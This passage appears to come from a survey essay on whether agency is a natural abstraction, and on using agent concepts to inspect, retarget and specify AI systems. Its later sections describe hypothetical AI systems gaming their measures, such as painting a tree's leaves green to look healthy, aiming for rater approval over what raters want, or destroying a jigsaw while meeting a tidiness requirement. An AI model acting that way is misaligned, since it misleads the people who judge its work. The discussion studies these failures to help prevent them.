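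A simulation could remove most of these choices. It would contain creatures that each look for one of several kinds of food, in surroundings that change at random. One network would receive images from cameras at random positions, and another, with a different architecture, would receive only sounds. They would learn from separate periods of the simulation, without labels or text. In a control world, the creatures would repeat the movements recorded in the first world, but the food would be somewhere else, so the same movements would no longer depend on where the food is.

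If goals are natural abstractions, both networks should learn to represent what each creature is looking for in the first world, and neither should in the control world. Moving the food or editing the represented goal should then change where both networks predict the creature will go. If networks agree only because of human-made data, they should share no such goal variable in either world. If they agree because of their designs, any similarity should be about as strong in the control world as in the first. None of the researchers above ran this experiment.

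## Whether agency depends on the observer

Anyone who built such a simulation would have to decide where each creature ends and which of its movements count as looking for food. David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can avoid such choices. On their view, whether a system is an agent depends on the reference frame, so two observers with different frames may reach opposite verdicts and both be correct.

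### Four choices behind one verdict

Abel and colleagues adapt a 2009 definition by Barandiaran and two co-authors, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. An observer has to settle something else before judging whether a system has any of these properties.

The observer has to decide where to draw the boundary between a system and its environment. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. Similarly, an engineer can draw a learning program's boundary around its whole neural network or around only the last few layers, so that the earlier layers become part of the environment. This choice can change which policy is best, because the last layers can use only the information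 that reaches them.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises the problem of a regress. If an outside agent has to draw a system's boundary, then another agent has to draw that agent's boundary, and so on. The proposed solution is a system that determines its own boundary. A cell comes close, since it builds and repairs its own membrane. But the regress may be harmless, because an agent may be able to draw a system's boundary without anyone having drawn its own, just as a surveyor can choose a point to measure from without having been measured.

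Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model. Some cases are easy. A wall doesn't cause its own fall when a wrecking ball hits it, whereas a bird does seem to be the source of its wingbeats. But suppose someone steers a toy car by remote control. If the model includes the driver, Kenton and colleagues' causal test should trace the car's behaviour to the driver's decisions. If the model leaves the driver out, the car itself appears to change its policy whenever someone alters the track.

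To say whether a system has a goal, the observer needs a standard for which goals are meaningful, because everything has a goal in a trivial sense. Abel and colleagues point out that a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Jørgensen and colleagues note that treating the rock as an agent that values all outcomes equally never leads to a false prediction, but only because it never leads to a substantial one. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system has at least a trivial description in terms of both goals and beliefs.

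*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes that the beliefs an observer attributes to a system must also fit what happens inside it, which gives the observer less freedom in choosing them. (A POMDP is a decision task in which the agent can't see the whole state.) Suppose an observer interprets a mouse's internal states as degrees of confidence about whether the cheese is on the left or the right. The mouse starts out with no idea, and each smell from the left is four times as likely if the cheese is there. The mouse should be 80% confident that the cheese is on the left after one smell from that side, and about 94% confident after two. If the mouse is in the same internal state in both cases, no single degree of confidence fits that state, and the observer has to give up this interpretation.

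Adaptivity depends on which changes in behaviour count. A mouse might follow the rule "if the cheese is on the left, go left; otherwise, go right". It is adaptive if any change in its output counts, because it turns when the cheese moves, but not if only a change of rule counts. Abel and some of the same colleagues had already shown that any policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on this choice.

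With these four points, Abel and colleagues make a good case that judgements about agency can depend on the frame, particularly for borderline systems such as thermostats, but they don't quite establish that every such judgement does. A system with no meaningful goal by any reasonable standard isn't an agent in any reasonable frame, wherever one draws its boundary. And a person who notices that the heating switch now cools the room, and stops pressing it, might count as an agent in all of them. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

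### From relative to arbitrary

Abel and colleagues also call the choices behind a frame arbitrary, but a quantity can be relative without being arbitrary in any troubling way. Suppose a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train that passes a platform at 30 metres per second. Her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the platform, and neither answer is more correct. But once an observer chooses a frame, that frame determines the passenger's velocity. Anyone can convert one answer into the other by adding or subtracting 30. Observers in both frames also agree that she is moving 1 metre per second faster than the seated passengers.

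Judgements about agency can be just as definite once the frame is fixed. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness gives a single number for a given goal, set of possible actions and model of what those actions do. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes a similar approach. It defines an agent as a system that can keep itself in existence, has stable high-level states, and can affect the outside world. Each condition depends on choices such as what counts as outside and how far ahead to look. The paper treats these choices as part of specifying a level of description, "not an arbitrary observer effect", and compares systems only under the same choices.

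Nobody has a general rule for converting between frames, but there are some partial results. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system must score at least as high on goals about tomorrow as on goals about next week. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that non-trivial agency can't emerge at higher levels in some cases, so an observer can't always make an agent appear by choosing a coarser description.

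Comparisons of agency between systems are also less stable than comparisons between velocities. Suppose cheese and shade are each equally likely to be on the left or the right, independently of each other. One mouse always goes to the cheese and another always to the shade. If the goal is cheese, the first mouse gets the maximum score of 0.69 and the second gets 0. If the goal is shade, the scores swap. An observer could avoid choosing a goal by giving each mouse its highest score over all possible goals, which is 0.69 for both. But that score is informative only if the observer excludes goals about the mouse's own movements, which is another choice of frame.

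The choice of frame is less arbitrary for agency than for velocity in one respect, because some descriptions of an agent predict much better than others, while physics works equally well from the train and from the platform. For example, Orseau and colleagues' triangle was far easier to predict as an agent that could switch goals than as one with a fixed goal. Abel and colleagues suggest, in the spirit of Dennett, that observers might choose frames by how well those frames predict or explain, but they leave open which principles for choosing are defensible.

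Philosopher Jenann Ismael's *How Do Causes Depend on Us* distinguishes several ways in which a concept can depend on people. Sometimes a statement leaves out a parameter that the context supplies. For example, "She is walking at 1 metre per second", said of a passenger on a train, leaves out that her speed is relative to the train. In other cases, the concept refers to one of many similar physical things, and only facts about people explain why they single out that one. Visible light, for example, is a band of wavelengths as real as any other, but it has a name because human eyes can detect it.

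A system's boundary seems to be a parameter that observers can state. The standard for a meaningful goal may instead reflect what people happen to care about, much as the category of visible light reflects what human eyes can detect. That kind of frame dependence would conflict with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which implies that the structure of the world explains why observers single out agents.

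### Is an agent a natural kind?

SJ Beard argues in *Agency is not a natural kind* (2026) that the structure of the world doesn't single agents out. Beard defines a natural kind as a category that reflects how the world is, rather than one that people constructed to serve their interests. Such a category should either have a clear boundary, as gold does (atoms with 79 protons), or rest on a clear property that everything has to some degree, as mass does. Beard doesn't think agency meets either condition.

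Derek Parfit's view of personal identity inspired Beard's view of agency. Parfit held that being the same person as before consists only in facts such as how much of one's memory and character has carried over. "The same person" is a useful summary of these facts, but it can fail in unusual cases. Beard thinks "agent" similarly summarises facts about how a system makes decisions and acts on them. This summary works well when people deal with one another, but may mislead them about AI systems.

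Beard's main worry is that people who think of agents as a natural kind will assume that real agents maximise utility and that humans and animals are imperfect versions of them. The usual argument that real agents maximise utility is that others can exploit an agent whose preferences don't fit a utility function. Beard replies that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without being exploitable. Someone might prefer being a good writer to a mediocre one, and a good lawyer to a mediocre one, but have no preference between writing and law. If they accepted every swap they had no objection to, they might go from good writer to good lawyer to mediocre writer. They can avoid this by refusing any swap that isn't a definite improvement, without ranking writing against law.

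Several readers replied that this is a criticism of utility maximisation, not of agency. One can call something an agent without assuming that it has a utility function, whether it is a bacterium, a coalition of the kind Ngo describes, or a person full of conflicting habits. Beard conceded that the focus on utility may have been misplaced, but suspected that many people assume agents will inevitably try to become rational. The contract between John and David is an argument for a version of that assumption, so defining agents more broadly doesn't entirely resolve the issue.

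Another reader asked what notion of natural kind Beard had in mind. On a view that goes back to Quine, a concept is natural enough if it is useful within science, and agency would qualify as easily as many other concepts in biology. Beard largely accepted this and wrote that "natural kind" is probably not a natural kind either, because what counts as a clear boundary may itself depend on people's interests.

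Whether agency passes Quine's test depends on how much the concept explains, which biologists disagree about. Some argue that all organisms are agents, and that neither their mechanisms nor natural selection can explain their agency. DiFrisco and Gawne reject this idea in *Biological agency* as theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it to all life risks implying a hidden self-awareness. A milder objection in the same article is that the term adds little, since even the most gene-centred biologists already accept that many organisms adapt their behaviour to circumstances.

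Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* proposes a stricter test than usefulness. A scientific concept of agency should have a place among the causes in nature and be indispensable to explanation. The second requirement is hard to meet if a chemical model could in principle replace every statement about what a bacterium is looking for. Quine's test of usefulness is easier to pass, because a concept can be useful to people who can't solve the chemical equations. Agency probably passes it in psychology and economics, where researchers routinely predict people's behavior from their goals, but the case in evolutionary biology is much weaker. Even a clear pass would show only that the concept is useful to human scientists, which is less than the natural abstraction hypothesis claims.

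Another reply was that evolution and reinforcement learning make agency a fairly natural concept, at least for organisms that can sense, move and handle things. Beard agreed that such processes probably produce some degree of goal-directedness, but said that evolution often produces solutions that are merely good enough. This exchange is mostly about whether selection produces agents, and it leaves open whether all observers would group the results together.

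Beard also argues that treating AI systems as agents could do harm, even as a precaution. In Beard's telling, the physicist Leo Szilard advised workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. This helped them to be careful and had no effect on the uranium, but treating AI systems as agents might change the systems. If people write about AI systems as single-minded pursuers of goals, and developers train new systems on that text or design their training around that assumption, this could help to make the new systems fit the description. That is a reason to describe AI systems carefully, but it has little bearing on whether agency is a natural concept.

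### Too many abstractions to choose from

Different observers might settle on different concepts of agency. In December 2022, Charlie Steiner objected that there may be too many natural abstractions, using human values as his example. People describe one another in many vocabularies, and several different abstractions are called "human values". If one of them is natural, it seems just as plausible that nearly all of them are. A person and an AI system could then both have natural concepts of human values, but not the same one.

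The word "agent" has several meanings. In a very broad sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, anything that causes a change in something else is an agent. *Concepts of Agency* (Moss, 2024) describes narrower concepts that the philosopher Samir Okasha set out. The weakest requires only that a thing move because of something inside it, and the strongest requires action that expresses a prior intention. Those in between involve some standard of success but require less mental sophistication than the strongest. A wind-up toy is an agent in the weakest of these senses, a bacterium in some of the intermediate ones, and a person in all of them.

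*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others. An abstraction is more natural if efficient learning algorithms learn it more readily and if it is easier to find in efficient representations of the world. Observers should therefore tend to use the most natural version, which the essay suggests is a minimal model of what the versions have in common. When a reader asked what such a model could be used for, the reply was that it would be safe for a powerful AI system to optimise, but the reply gave no argument for this.

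For agents, the minimal model could be nearly useless. All of Okasha's concepts require the source of the action to be internal, but a definition with only this requirement would count the wind-up toy as an agent and would not require the adaptation that the causal test is meant to detect. Ranking abstractions by how easily systems learn them is more promising, but someone would have to do the ranking before using it to answer Steiner's objection.

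Observers may also differ in what they can detect. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that for any abstraction, one could probably build an observer with different senses that would fail to form it. An observer without colour vision, for example, might never form the concept "blue". This is right about observers whose senses are fixed, but some observers can extend their senses, as people did by building infrared cameras. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the observers make the same predictions about the same observables. For agents, those observables would have to include actions and their consequences, since an observer who saw only still pictures of mice would have little use for the concept of an agent.

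### When a cheap substitute is good enough

Steiner next objects in *Take 5* that a learner may never acquire a good abstraction because it already has a solution that works well enough. Once a neural network has found one solution to a problem, training does little to push it toward another, an effect researchers call gradient starvation. The solution it finds first may depend on how its training began. Methods that make a network explore more can help, but the network may forget its earlier solution when it finds a better one.

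A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a network has to predict whether an animal will turn left or right. In a standard training method, each example pushes the network's output in proportion to the probability the network gave to the wrong answer. At first that probability is 0.5. The network then learns a shortcut, such as "animals turn away from walls", and gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.05 when the shortcut works. Those examples now push the output a tenth as hard, so they do much less to make the network learn what the animal wants. But when a hungry animal heads for food beside a wall, the shortcut fails. The network gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.95, and the push is nearly twice as strong as at the start.

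How much a network's tendency to rely on shortcuts matters therefore depends on how often the shortcuts fail during training. The CoinRun results fit this, since networks trained on few levels developed few interpretable features. Steiner's objection is strongest for concepts that improve predictions only slightly or only in rare situations. Using agents' goals to predict their actions often helps much more than that, but perhaps not for a network trained on the same few agents doing the same few things.

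Steiner acknowledges that his objection doesn't apply to vital abstractions, those a system needs to do certain tasks. He suspects, however, that these are basic ones such as "discrete object", and that they don't include human values. "Agent" probably falls somewhere in between. A system can predict a thermostat or a wall-following triangle well without the concept, but would have a hard time predicting a chess player in an unfamiliar position without it.

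Wentworth replied that by "natural" he means something stronger than useful and weaker than vital. He calls an abstraction natural if distributed systems produced by local selection pressures would converge on it. Local selection improves a system in small steps, as evolution and neural network training do. Some useful abstractions are therefore not natural, because no series of small improvements leads to them. An abstraction can also be natural without being indispensable for any task.

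This definition makes laziness part of the claim. Evolution and training both take whatever improvement is nearby, so the question becomes whether their shortcuts converge. The definition also narrows the class of observers by excluding beings with unlimited computing power and handwritten programs. But the theorem about natural latents doesn't support the claim directly, because it contains no assumption about how either observer came to have its model. The claim must instead rest on evidence of convergence among trained systems, most of which comes from networks that learned from human photographs and text.

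Steiner similarly suggests counting only observers that search for solutions roughly as humans do. He notes that this gives up some of the appeal of universal abstractions and requires a much better understanding of how humans search. He also suggests building AI systems that explore more in a controlled way, or using information about humans during training so that a system learns the concepts people want it to learn. Concepts learned the second way might match human ones very well, but the match would not be evidence that they are natural.

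### Agents as a loose cluster

Definitions of an agent overlap but differ. Abel and colleagues list a boundary, a source of action, a goal and adaptivity. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) reports that Haidemariam lists intentionality, autonomy, adaptivity and living among other agents. "Agent" may therefore name a cluster of properties that often occur together, none of which alone settles whether something is an agent.

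Philosophers of science have worked out this idea for biological species. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) defines a homeostatic property cluster as a set of properties that tend to occur together because of causal mechanisms. The cluster can have blurred edges, and its members can have the properties in different ways. Members of a species resemble one another because they interbreed, share ancestors and have adapted to the same way of life. Hybrids blur the boundaries between species, but biologists can still infer a lot about an animal from its species.

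A category can be a natural abstraction even if its edges are blurred. Wentworth gives the example of a tree species, whose typical DNA sequence is approximately a natural latent. Biologists can estimate the sequence from any moderately large sample of the trees, and once they know it, they can learn little more about one sample from another. The few hybrids hardly affect this. Agents have no common sequence, so someone would have to find out what else a sample of agents reveals about other agents.

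*We are confused about agency* compares agency with life instead of with a single species. Living things work in many different ways, but they share some principles, such as evolution by natural selection, and some limits, such as the laws of thermodynamics. The essay suggests that agency likewise involves many mechanisms that solve common problems under common constraints. Its author is about 65% confident that people are not fundamentally confused about agency, and that probability theory, economics, computer science and related fields already contain most of the necessary concepts.

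Critics of the essay replied that the gaps in the theory of utility maximisation are a sign that a better theory remains to be found, much as problems with the speed of light led Einstein to rethink space and time. One argued that a theory of agents with limited computing power should become the theory of ideal agents as the limit is lifted. The author answered that this only constrains what such a theory would look like if it exists. Another critic pointed out that biologists before Darwin knew a great deal about living things but lacked some of the most important concepts. The comparison with life therefore supports both sides, since biology turned out to have deep unifying principles as well as great variety.

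There must also be a reason why the properties in a cluster occur together. In animals, the reason is plausibly natural selection, because senses, memory and the ability to move are more useful in combination. Developers of AI systems can supply the same properties separately. A language model may know a great deal about the world but have no body to maintain and no goal until someone writes a prompt. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* reports that Barandiaran and Almendros conclude, by their own conditions, that current language models are not agents, while more permissive researchers judge by behaviour. If AI systems can have some of the properties without the others, a list of which ones a system has will be more informative than a verdict on whether it is an agent. This is also the best support for Beard's concern, because people who see one of the properties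 in an AI system may wrongly assume that it has the others.

### What could settle these disputes

Much of the disagreement between Beard and the Quinean reader is about what "natural" means. Beard asks for a clear boundary or property, the reader asks for usefulness to science, and Wentworth asks for convergence among systems that local selection produces. Temperature meets all three criteria. "Agent" might meet the reader's and Wentworth's but not Beard's, and no experiment could show which of them is using "natural" correctly. Abel and colleagues' use of "arbitrary" is also partly a verbal matter, if they mean only that an observer has to choose a frame before judging.

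Whether observers converge on a concept of agency is a factual question. To help answer it, researchers could run the simulation of food-seeking creatures and vary how often simple shortcuts fail. If Steiner is right about laziness, networks should represent the creatures differently from one another when shortcuts usually work, and more similarly when they often fail. Researchers could also test the cluster view by measuring boundaries, world models, goals and adaptivity separately in many AI systems. If these properties occur together no more often than expected by chance, whatever links them in animals is not linking them in AI systems. In biology, the concept of agency would be worth keeping if it led researchers to experiments or predictions they would otherwise have missed.

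Mathematicians could replace Abel and colleagues' philosophical argument with a precise one. They would need to define a class of reasonable frames and work out which systems are agents in all of them, which are agents in none, and how to translate claims about agency from one frame to another. They could also try to find conditions under which local selection provably leads to natural latents, which would connect Wentworth's definition to his theorem. It is harder to settle whether a neat theory of limited agents exists, because even many failed attempts to find one wouldn't prove that none can exist.

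## Using agent abstractions to specify and check AI systems

Even if "agent" names only a loose cluster of properties, engineers might use the concept to make AI systems safer. They could look for agents inside a trained system, which requires a definition that misses few agents. They could replace the goal of an agent they find, provided the goal is stored somewhere they can edit it. They could also write a requirement in everyday terms and prove that the system's low-level behaviour meets it, but the proof is only useful if the high-level description keeps everything people care about. Researchers can't yet meet any of these conditions for large AI systems.

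### Looking for agents in a trained system

Training might produce a learned optimizer that nobody designed, so a developer may want to inspect a new system for one before releasing it. A missed agent could do far more harm than a false alarm, so the inspection needs high recall, meaning it catches nearly all the agents present.

*Is Interpretability All We Need?* (2023) proposes a modest version of such checking for language models, which can write in the voice of almost any character. A monitor would warn whenever the model simulated a character with undesirable traits, such as a supervillain. Nobody would need to act on the warning if the user had asked for a superhero comic, but if the user had asked for help planning a disarmament conference, the developer's software would discard the text and start again.

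Such a monitor can be useful even if it raises many false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 conference plans contain a villain, and the monitor catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless plans. It gives about 110 warnings, of which about 10 are correct. Rewriting 110 texts takes very little work, while retraining a whole system after a false alarm would take much more.

Developers can also show a monitor many examples of villains, but someone looking for an unknown agent with an unknown goal has no examples and needs a definition. The tests based on action selection provide definitions. To apply them, someone must first specify what counts as an action and which part of the network to test, and a large network has an enormous number of possible parts.

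Wentworth describes a small attempt at this kind of search in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023). He started from equations that biologists had fitted to the way *E. coli* swims towards sugar, and looked for a simple probabilistic model embedded in them, in which one hidden cause explains several signals. The conditions for a match were linear, so he could solve them, but tiny changes in the numbers produced very different models. He concluded that people rely on further constraints to recognise an agent, which his definition had left out. One likely constraint is that the variables in an agent's world model correspond to things in its surroundings.

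Finding no agent in a system wouldn't prove that the system was safe. A system that runs entirely on habits can still do damage, and several systems that each test as non-agents might form an agent together. *decomposing agency capabilities without desires* criticises the common assumption that future AI agents will be indivisible units, like single models. Developers could also build components that have important aspects of agency without being agents.

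### Can a tool stay a tool?

Ruthenis doubts that developers of powerful AI systems can avoid creating agents by building only tools, which would predict, explain or calculate but not pursue anything. *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* argues that modelling a complicated world efficiently requires the ability to navigate arbitrary mathematical environments, and that only an optimizer can do that. Together with the argument from varied training in *Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, this implies that a powerful enough system would become an optimizer even if its developers meant it only as a tool.

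Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in 2025. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes it as a system that would explain the world from observations but never act to please people or fulfil ideals. It could help with research and protect people against misaligned agents.

Both views could be partly right. A good forecaster may have to search for useful concepts and calculations, as Ruthenis argues, but it can do this without choosing its forecasts for their effects on the world. This is harder to ensure when people act on its forecasts. If a system predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. Training that rewards accuracy would then also reward forecasts that cause what they predict. Developers could reduce this risk by training only on forecasts that nobody saw before the outcome, though this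 would exclude much of the data from real use.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* calls for ways to measure and limit how much agency a system has, since companies will probably keep building agents. It argues that current benchmarks for AI agents confuse agency with intelligence because they measure things like reasoning and task completion.

### Retarget the Search

A developer may want to change a system's goal because the original goal was a mistake, because the system learned a different one, or because people have changed their minds. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposes to edit the goal directly, a plan he calls "Retarget the Search". It presupposes very good interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what happens inside a network. There are three steps, and each depends on an assumption:

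1. Find the system's internal concept of what people want it to aim at, such as the user's intention. This assumes that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, so that the system has such a concept.
2. Find the search process that the system uses to make plans. This assumes that training has produced a learned optimizer whose search works for many different goals.
3. Make the concept the target of the search. This assumes that the search reads its target from somewhere an engineer can overwrite, and that no other part of the system steers its actions towards something else.

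Wentworth thinks engineers would probably have to write the target in the system's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made. They would also have to repeat the edit during training to keep a half-formed search from acquiring a bad goal first. If everything worked, the plan would eliminate the inner alignment problem of making a trained system adopt the goal its developers chose, but they would still face the outer alignment problem of choosing the right goal. A slightly wrong target could be disastrous in a superintelligence, and Wentworth doesn't think the plan is robust enough to try on one.

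A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubted that powerful systems would work by general search. A model that can do 10^15 calculations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of its skill is in proposing them. For example, if a system has learned to propose only ways of making money, changing the final comparison from "most profitable" to "most helpful" would just select the most helpful way of making money.

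Another reader gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that searches through moves but relies on specialised knowledge about which positions lead to a win. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, most of that knowledge would be useless. The program would still search, but badly, until it had learned which positions lead to having more pawns.

The reply was that a general search can produce its own shortcuts by temporarily ignoring some of the constraints. In a maze, it can ignore the walls and measure the straight line to the exit. If the exit is 3 metres east and 4 metres north, any route must be at least 5 metres long, which helps to rule out bad routes. The same calculation works for any other exit, so it doesn't need to change with the goal. This works well for mazes, but ignoring some of the rules of chess may not give shortcuts as good as Stockfish's.

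A search may also generate subgoals. For example, someone who wants milk for their coffee first has to get to the shop and then find the milk. The engineer would need to replace only the outermost goal and let the system choose its own subgoals.

Wentworth still had the same plan three years later, in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), but some readers questioned whether minds have a single goal that anyone could replace. One reader imagined a clever person living comfortably on a desert island for 50 years, and asked what small edit to their mind would make them spend much of that time on one hard problem in number theory. An edit might keep the person working for ten minutes, but over the years their habits, principles and other interests would return, and they would wonder why they were working on this problem. An edit that stopped them from wondering this would probably also damage their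 ability to decide which questions are worth asking, and they need that ability to solve the problem.

Another reader had argued that people can plan for goals they don't have almost as well as for their own, which suggests that planning can be separated from goals, at least for a short time. The critic mostly accepted this for short periods and, after a few hours of looking for a lasting edit, had found none but was slightly more optimistic. So they mainly disagree about whether the new goal would last, which matters a great deal for a system that acts for months.

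### Attempts to find goals inside networks

*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) reports a small test of Wentworth's plan. The researcher trained a network with about 5 million weights (the numbers adjusted during training) to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. Players try to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools. Many tasks depend on earlier ones. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The researcher hoped this variety would lead the network to learn a kind of planning that could serve different goals.

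The researcher first looked for goals in the network's internal activity. Probes of this activity accurately predicted what the player would collect, make or achieve next, but probes that saw only the game's current state did about as well. The state often makes a sensible player's next step obvious, so the probes hadn't found a separate representation of a goal. Adding the patterns they had found to the network's activity didn't make it pursue other goals.

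Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the network further, rewarding each for only one thing, such as killing cows or making torches, and then transferred the weights that had changed most back into the original network. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the copy on its task. When the original received the changed weights for two tasks, it usually pursued both.

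The researcher interprets these weights as reflexes tied to particular goals, not as a planner with a replaceable target. Each task had its own set of weights, although the sets for similar tasks, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, overlapped considerably. The method also needs training on the new goal to find which weights to change, so it falls well short of Wentworth's plan, in which an engineer would write in a new goal without further training.

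*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues (2024, 2025) and Bush and colleagues (2025), who found long-range planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The network had learned to search both forwards from the current position and backwards from the solution, but Sokoban isn't suitable for testing whether the search can be given a different goal. Retargeting requires long-range planning and an adjustable goal in the same network. The Craftax network had partly adjustable goals but no long-range planning, and the Sokoban network gave no evidence of an adjustable goal.

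Goals are harder to distinguish from beliefs in language models. Arghal and colleagues decoded a model's internal map, which includes a goal square. An engineer who moved that square might make the model walk somewhere else, but this would change the model's belief about where the target is and leave its goal of reaching the target the same.

Wentworth has also warned that anyone who tries to apply natural latents directly to language models is probably deeply confused about natural abstractions, language and agency. His yearly plans suggest one reason: the theory explains little about how a network represents information. Researchers often choose a unit of representation in advance, such as a single neuron or a direction in the network's activity, and then find that it represents several unrelated concepts. Wentworth thinks they should instead discover which units the network uses, and describes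 this part of the theory as wide open.

To retarget a system, an engineer would have to locate the part that sets its goal. *Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* (2024) points out that the engineer would also have to know which goal to choose and how the system encodes that goal.

### The pointers problem

A gardener who plants a tree wants the tree to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. But "tree" and "healthy" are latent variables in the gardener's model of the world, inferred from colours and shapes. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asks what such variables correspond to in the world, or in another system's model, and how to turn that correspondence into an objective for an AI system.

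If Λ_H stands for the latent variables in the gardener's model, the gardener's values are a function u(Λ_H). An assistant has its own model M_A with its own latents Λ_A. To help, it needs a translation t that computes the gardener's variables from its own. It can then choose the action a that maximises

E[ u(t(Λ_A)) | a, M_A ].

Without t, the assistant might maximise the gardener's estimate instead. Suppose watering gives the tree a 90% chance of being healthy, and the gardener will judge the result from a photograph. A healthy tree looks green and a sick one looks brown. If the assistant paints the leaves green, the tree will probably die but will always look healthy, so painting scores better than watering. Wentworth's own example is an AI system that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Most pictures from a world with a hidden genocide look normal,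 so the system may learn that people only object to killings that get into the news.

Some variables in a person's model have no translation into an accurate one. A person may care about the happiness of ghosts, but if there are no ghosts, nothing in an accurate model corresponds to it. The assistant could use the person's model instead, but then it would inherit the person's mistakes. Other variables correspond to something real that the person will never observe, such as the happiness of a stranger in another country. If nothing the person does affects the stranger, their choices may not reveal that they care about the stranger's happiness.

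Natural latents would show that a translation exists in favourable cases. Suppose the leaves and the roots each reveal whether the tree is healthy, and are otherwise independent. The gardener's concept of health is then a natural latent over them. If the assistant makes the same predictions about leaves and roots as the gardener, and its own latents mediate between them, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that t exists for this concept. Engineers would still have to find t, and the theorem doesn't cover variables that the observations leave uncertain. For example, people care whether a smile expresses happiness or hides pain, but the two can look the same.

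The theorem might also fail to cover concepts that depend on how human minds work. A reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* argued that "love" and "humour" may be natural for humans but not for AI systems. A system that predicts people well would probably still need some model of both, but it might divide them up differently.

Even a perfect translation wouldn't determine which goal to choose. A system that understood the gardener completely would have separate concepts of a healthy tree, a tree that looks healthy, a tree that the gardener would praise, and whatever the gardener would want after learning more about trees. An engineer could use the translation to find each concept, but would still have to decide which one to use and how much water the tree is worth. A follow-up essay, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), likewise treats telling the AI to do what people would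 want as a problem that remains after translation.

Leaving the choice to ordinary training is risky. Developers often reward systems for behavior that human raters approve of, but raters make systematic mistakes. A system that aims for approval therefore earns more reward than one that aims for what the raters want, even if both systems understand both concepts perfectly. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth gives this kind of training roughly a 10% chance of producing systems that want what people want, though he expects the systems to learn the necessary concepts.

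### A tidy room and a broken jigsaw

Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by writing a narrower requirement. Suppose a family tells a cleaning robot to leave the living room tidy. The robot's high-level description f(s) of the room's detailed state s records only the number of objects on the floor and the amount of dust. The requirement R is that both are zero. If this description is a sound abstraction, a high-level plan that achieves R has a low-level version that achieves it too. The family can then check a short plan instead of thousands of wheel and arm movements.

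The guarantee covers only R(f(s)). If a half-finished jigsaw is on the floor, the robot could slide a board under it and lift it onto the table, or sweep the pieces into a box. Both actions leave the floor clear, so they have the same high-level description. If the robot sweeps up the pieces, the family loses several evenings of work, but the robot still satisfies the requirement and every step of the proof is correct.

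Optimisation makes this kind of damage more likely. Say the robot knows 100 ways of clearing the room, of which 95 keep the jigsaw intact and five destroy it. The five destructive ways are the fastest, because being careful takes time. A robot that picks a way at random destroys the jigsaw 5% of the time. A robot that makes k random picks and uses the fastest destroys it with probability

1 − 0.95^k,

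which is 40% for ten picks and 92% for fifty. A better search therefore makes the robot more dangerous, although its description of the room and the family's requirement haven't changed.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it. The follow-up essay on the pointers problem concludes that an approximate description of people's values is almost never good enough. Wentworth replies in effect that approximation is harmless if it holds everywhere. Let V(x) be the true value of plan x and U(x) the robot's score for it, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If x is the best plan by the robot's score and y is the best by true value, then

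V(x) ≥ U(x) − ε ≥ U(y) − ε ≥ V(y) − 2ε.

If the score is never wrong by more than ε, the robot's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best plan. Suppose the cleaning robot's score is correct except that it leaves out the jigsaw, which is worth 50 points. The score is right for 95 plans and wrong by 50 for the other five. The average error is 2.5 points, but ε is 50, so the guarantee is almost useless. Testing on randomly chosen plans would make the score look much better than it is.

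Wentworth hopes that researchers can find definitions that stay accurate however hard someone optimises for them, which he calls "True Names". His example is a device that must not leak secrets by radio. Requiring zero correlation between the radio signal and the secret is not enough. If the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio sends its square, the correlation is zero, but a listener can still tell whether the secret is 0. That gives the listener about 0.92 bits of information about the secret. Requiring zero mutual information would ensure that a listener learns nothing about the secret from the signal, because mutual information measures every kind of statistical dependence. So such definitions exist for some concepts, but nobody has one for "tidy", let alone for "what the family wants".

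The family could add the jigsaw to the robot's description of the room, but the robot might then damage something else they forgot to mention. Wentworth generally advises discovering the right description by studying the system instead of choosing one by hand. A summary of everything about the room that still matters the next day would include whether the jigsaw is intact. But it would also include the position of every cushion, so someone would still have to tell the robot which changes are acceptable.

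Another approach is to limit the optimisation. If the robot chose at random from the fastest 50 of its 100 plans, it would destroy the jigsaw 10% of the time, whereas if it searched for the fastest plan, it would nearly always destroy it. Choosing at random would make the robot slower, and a 10% risk may still be too high when the possible damage is worse than a broken jigsaw.

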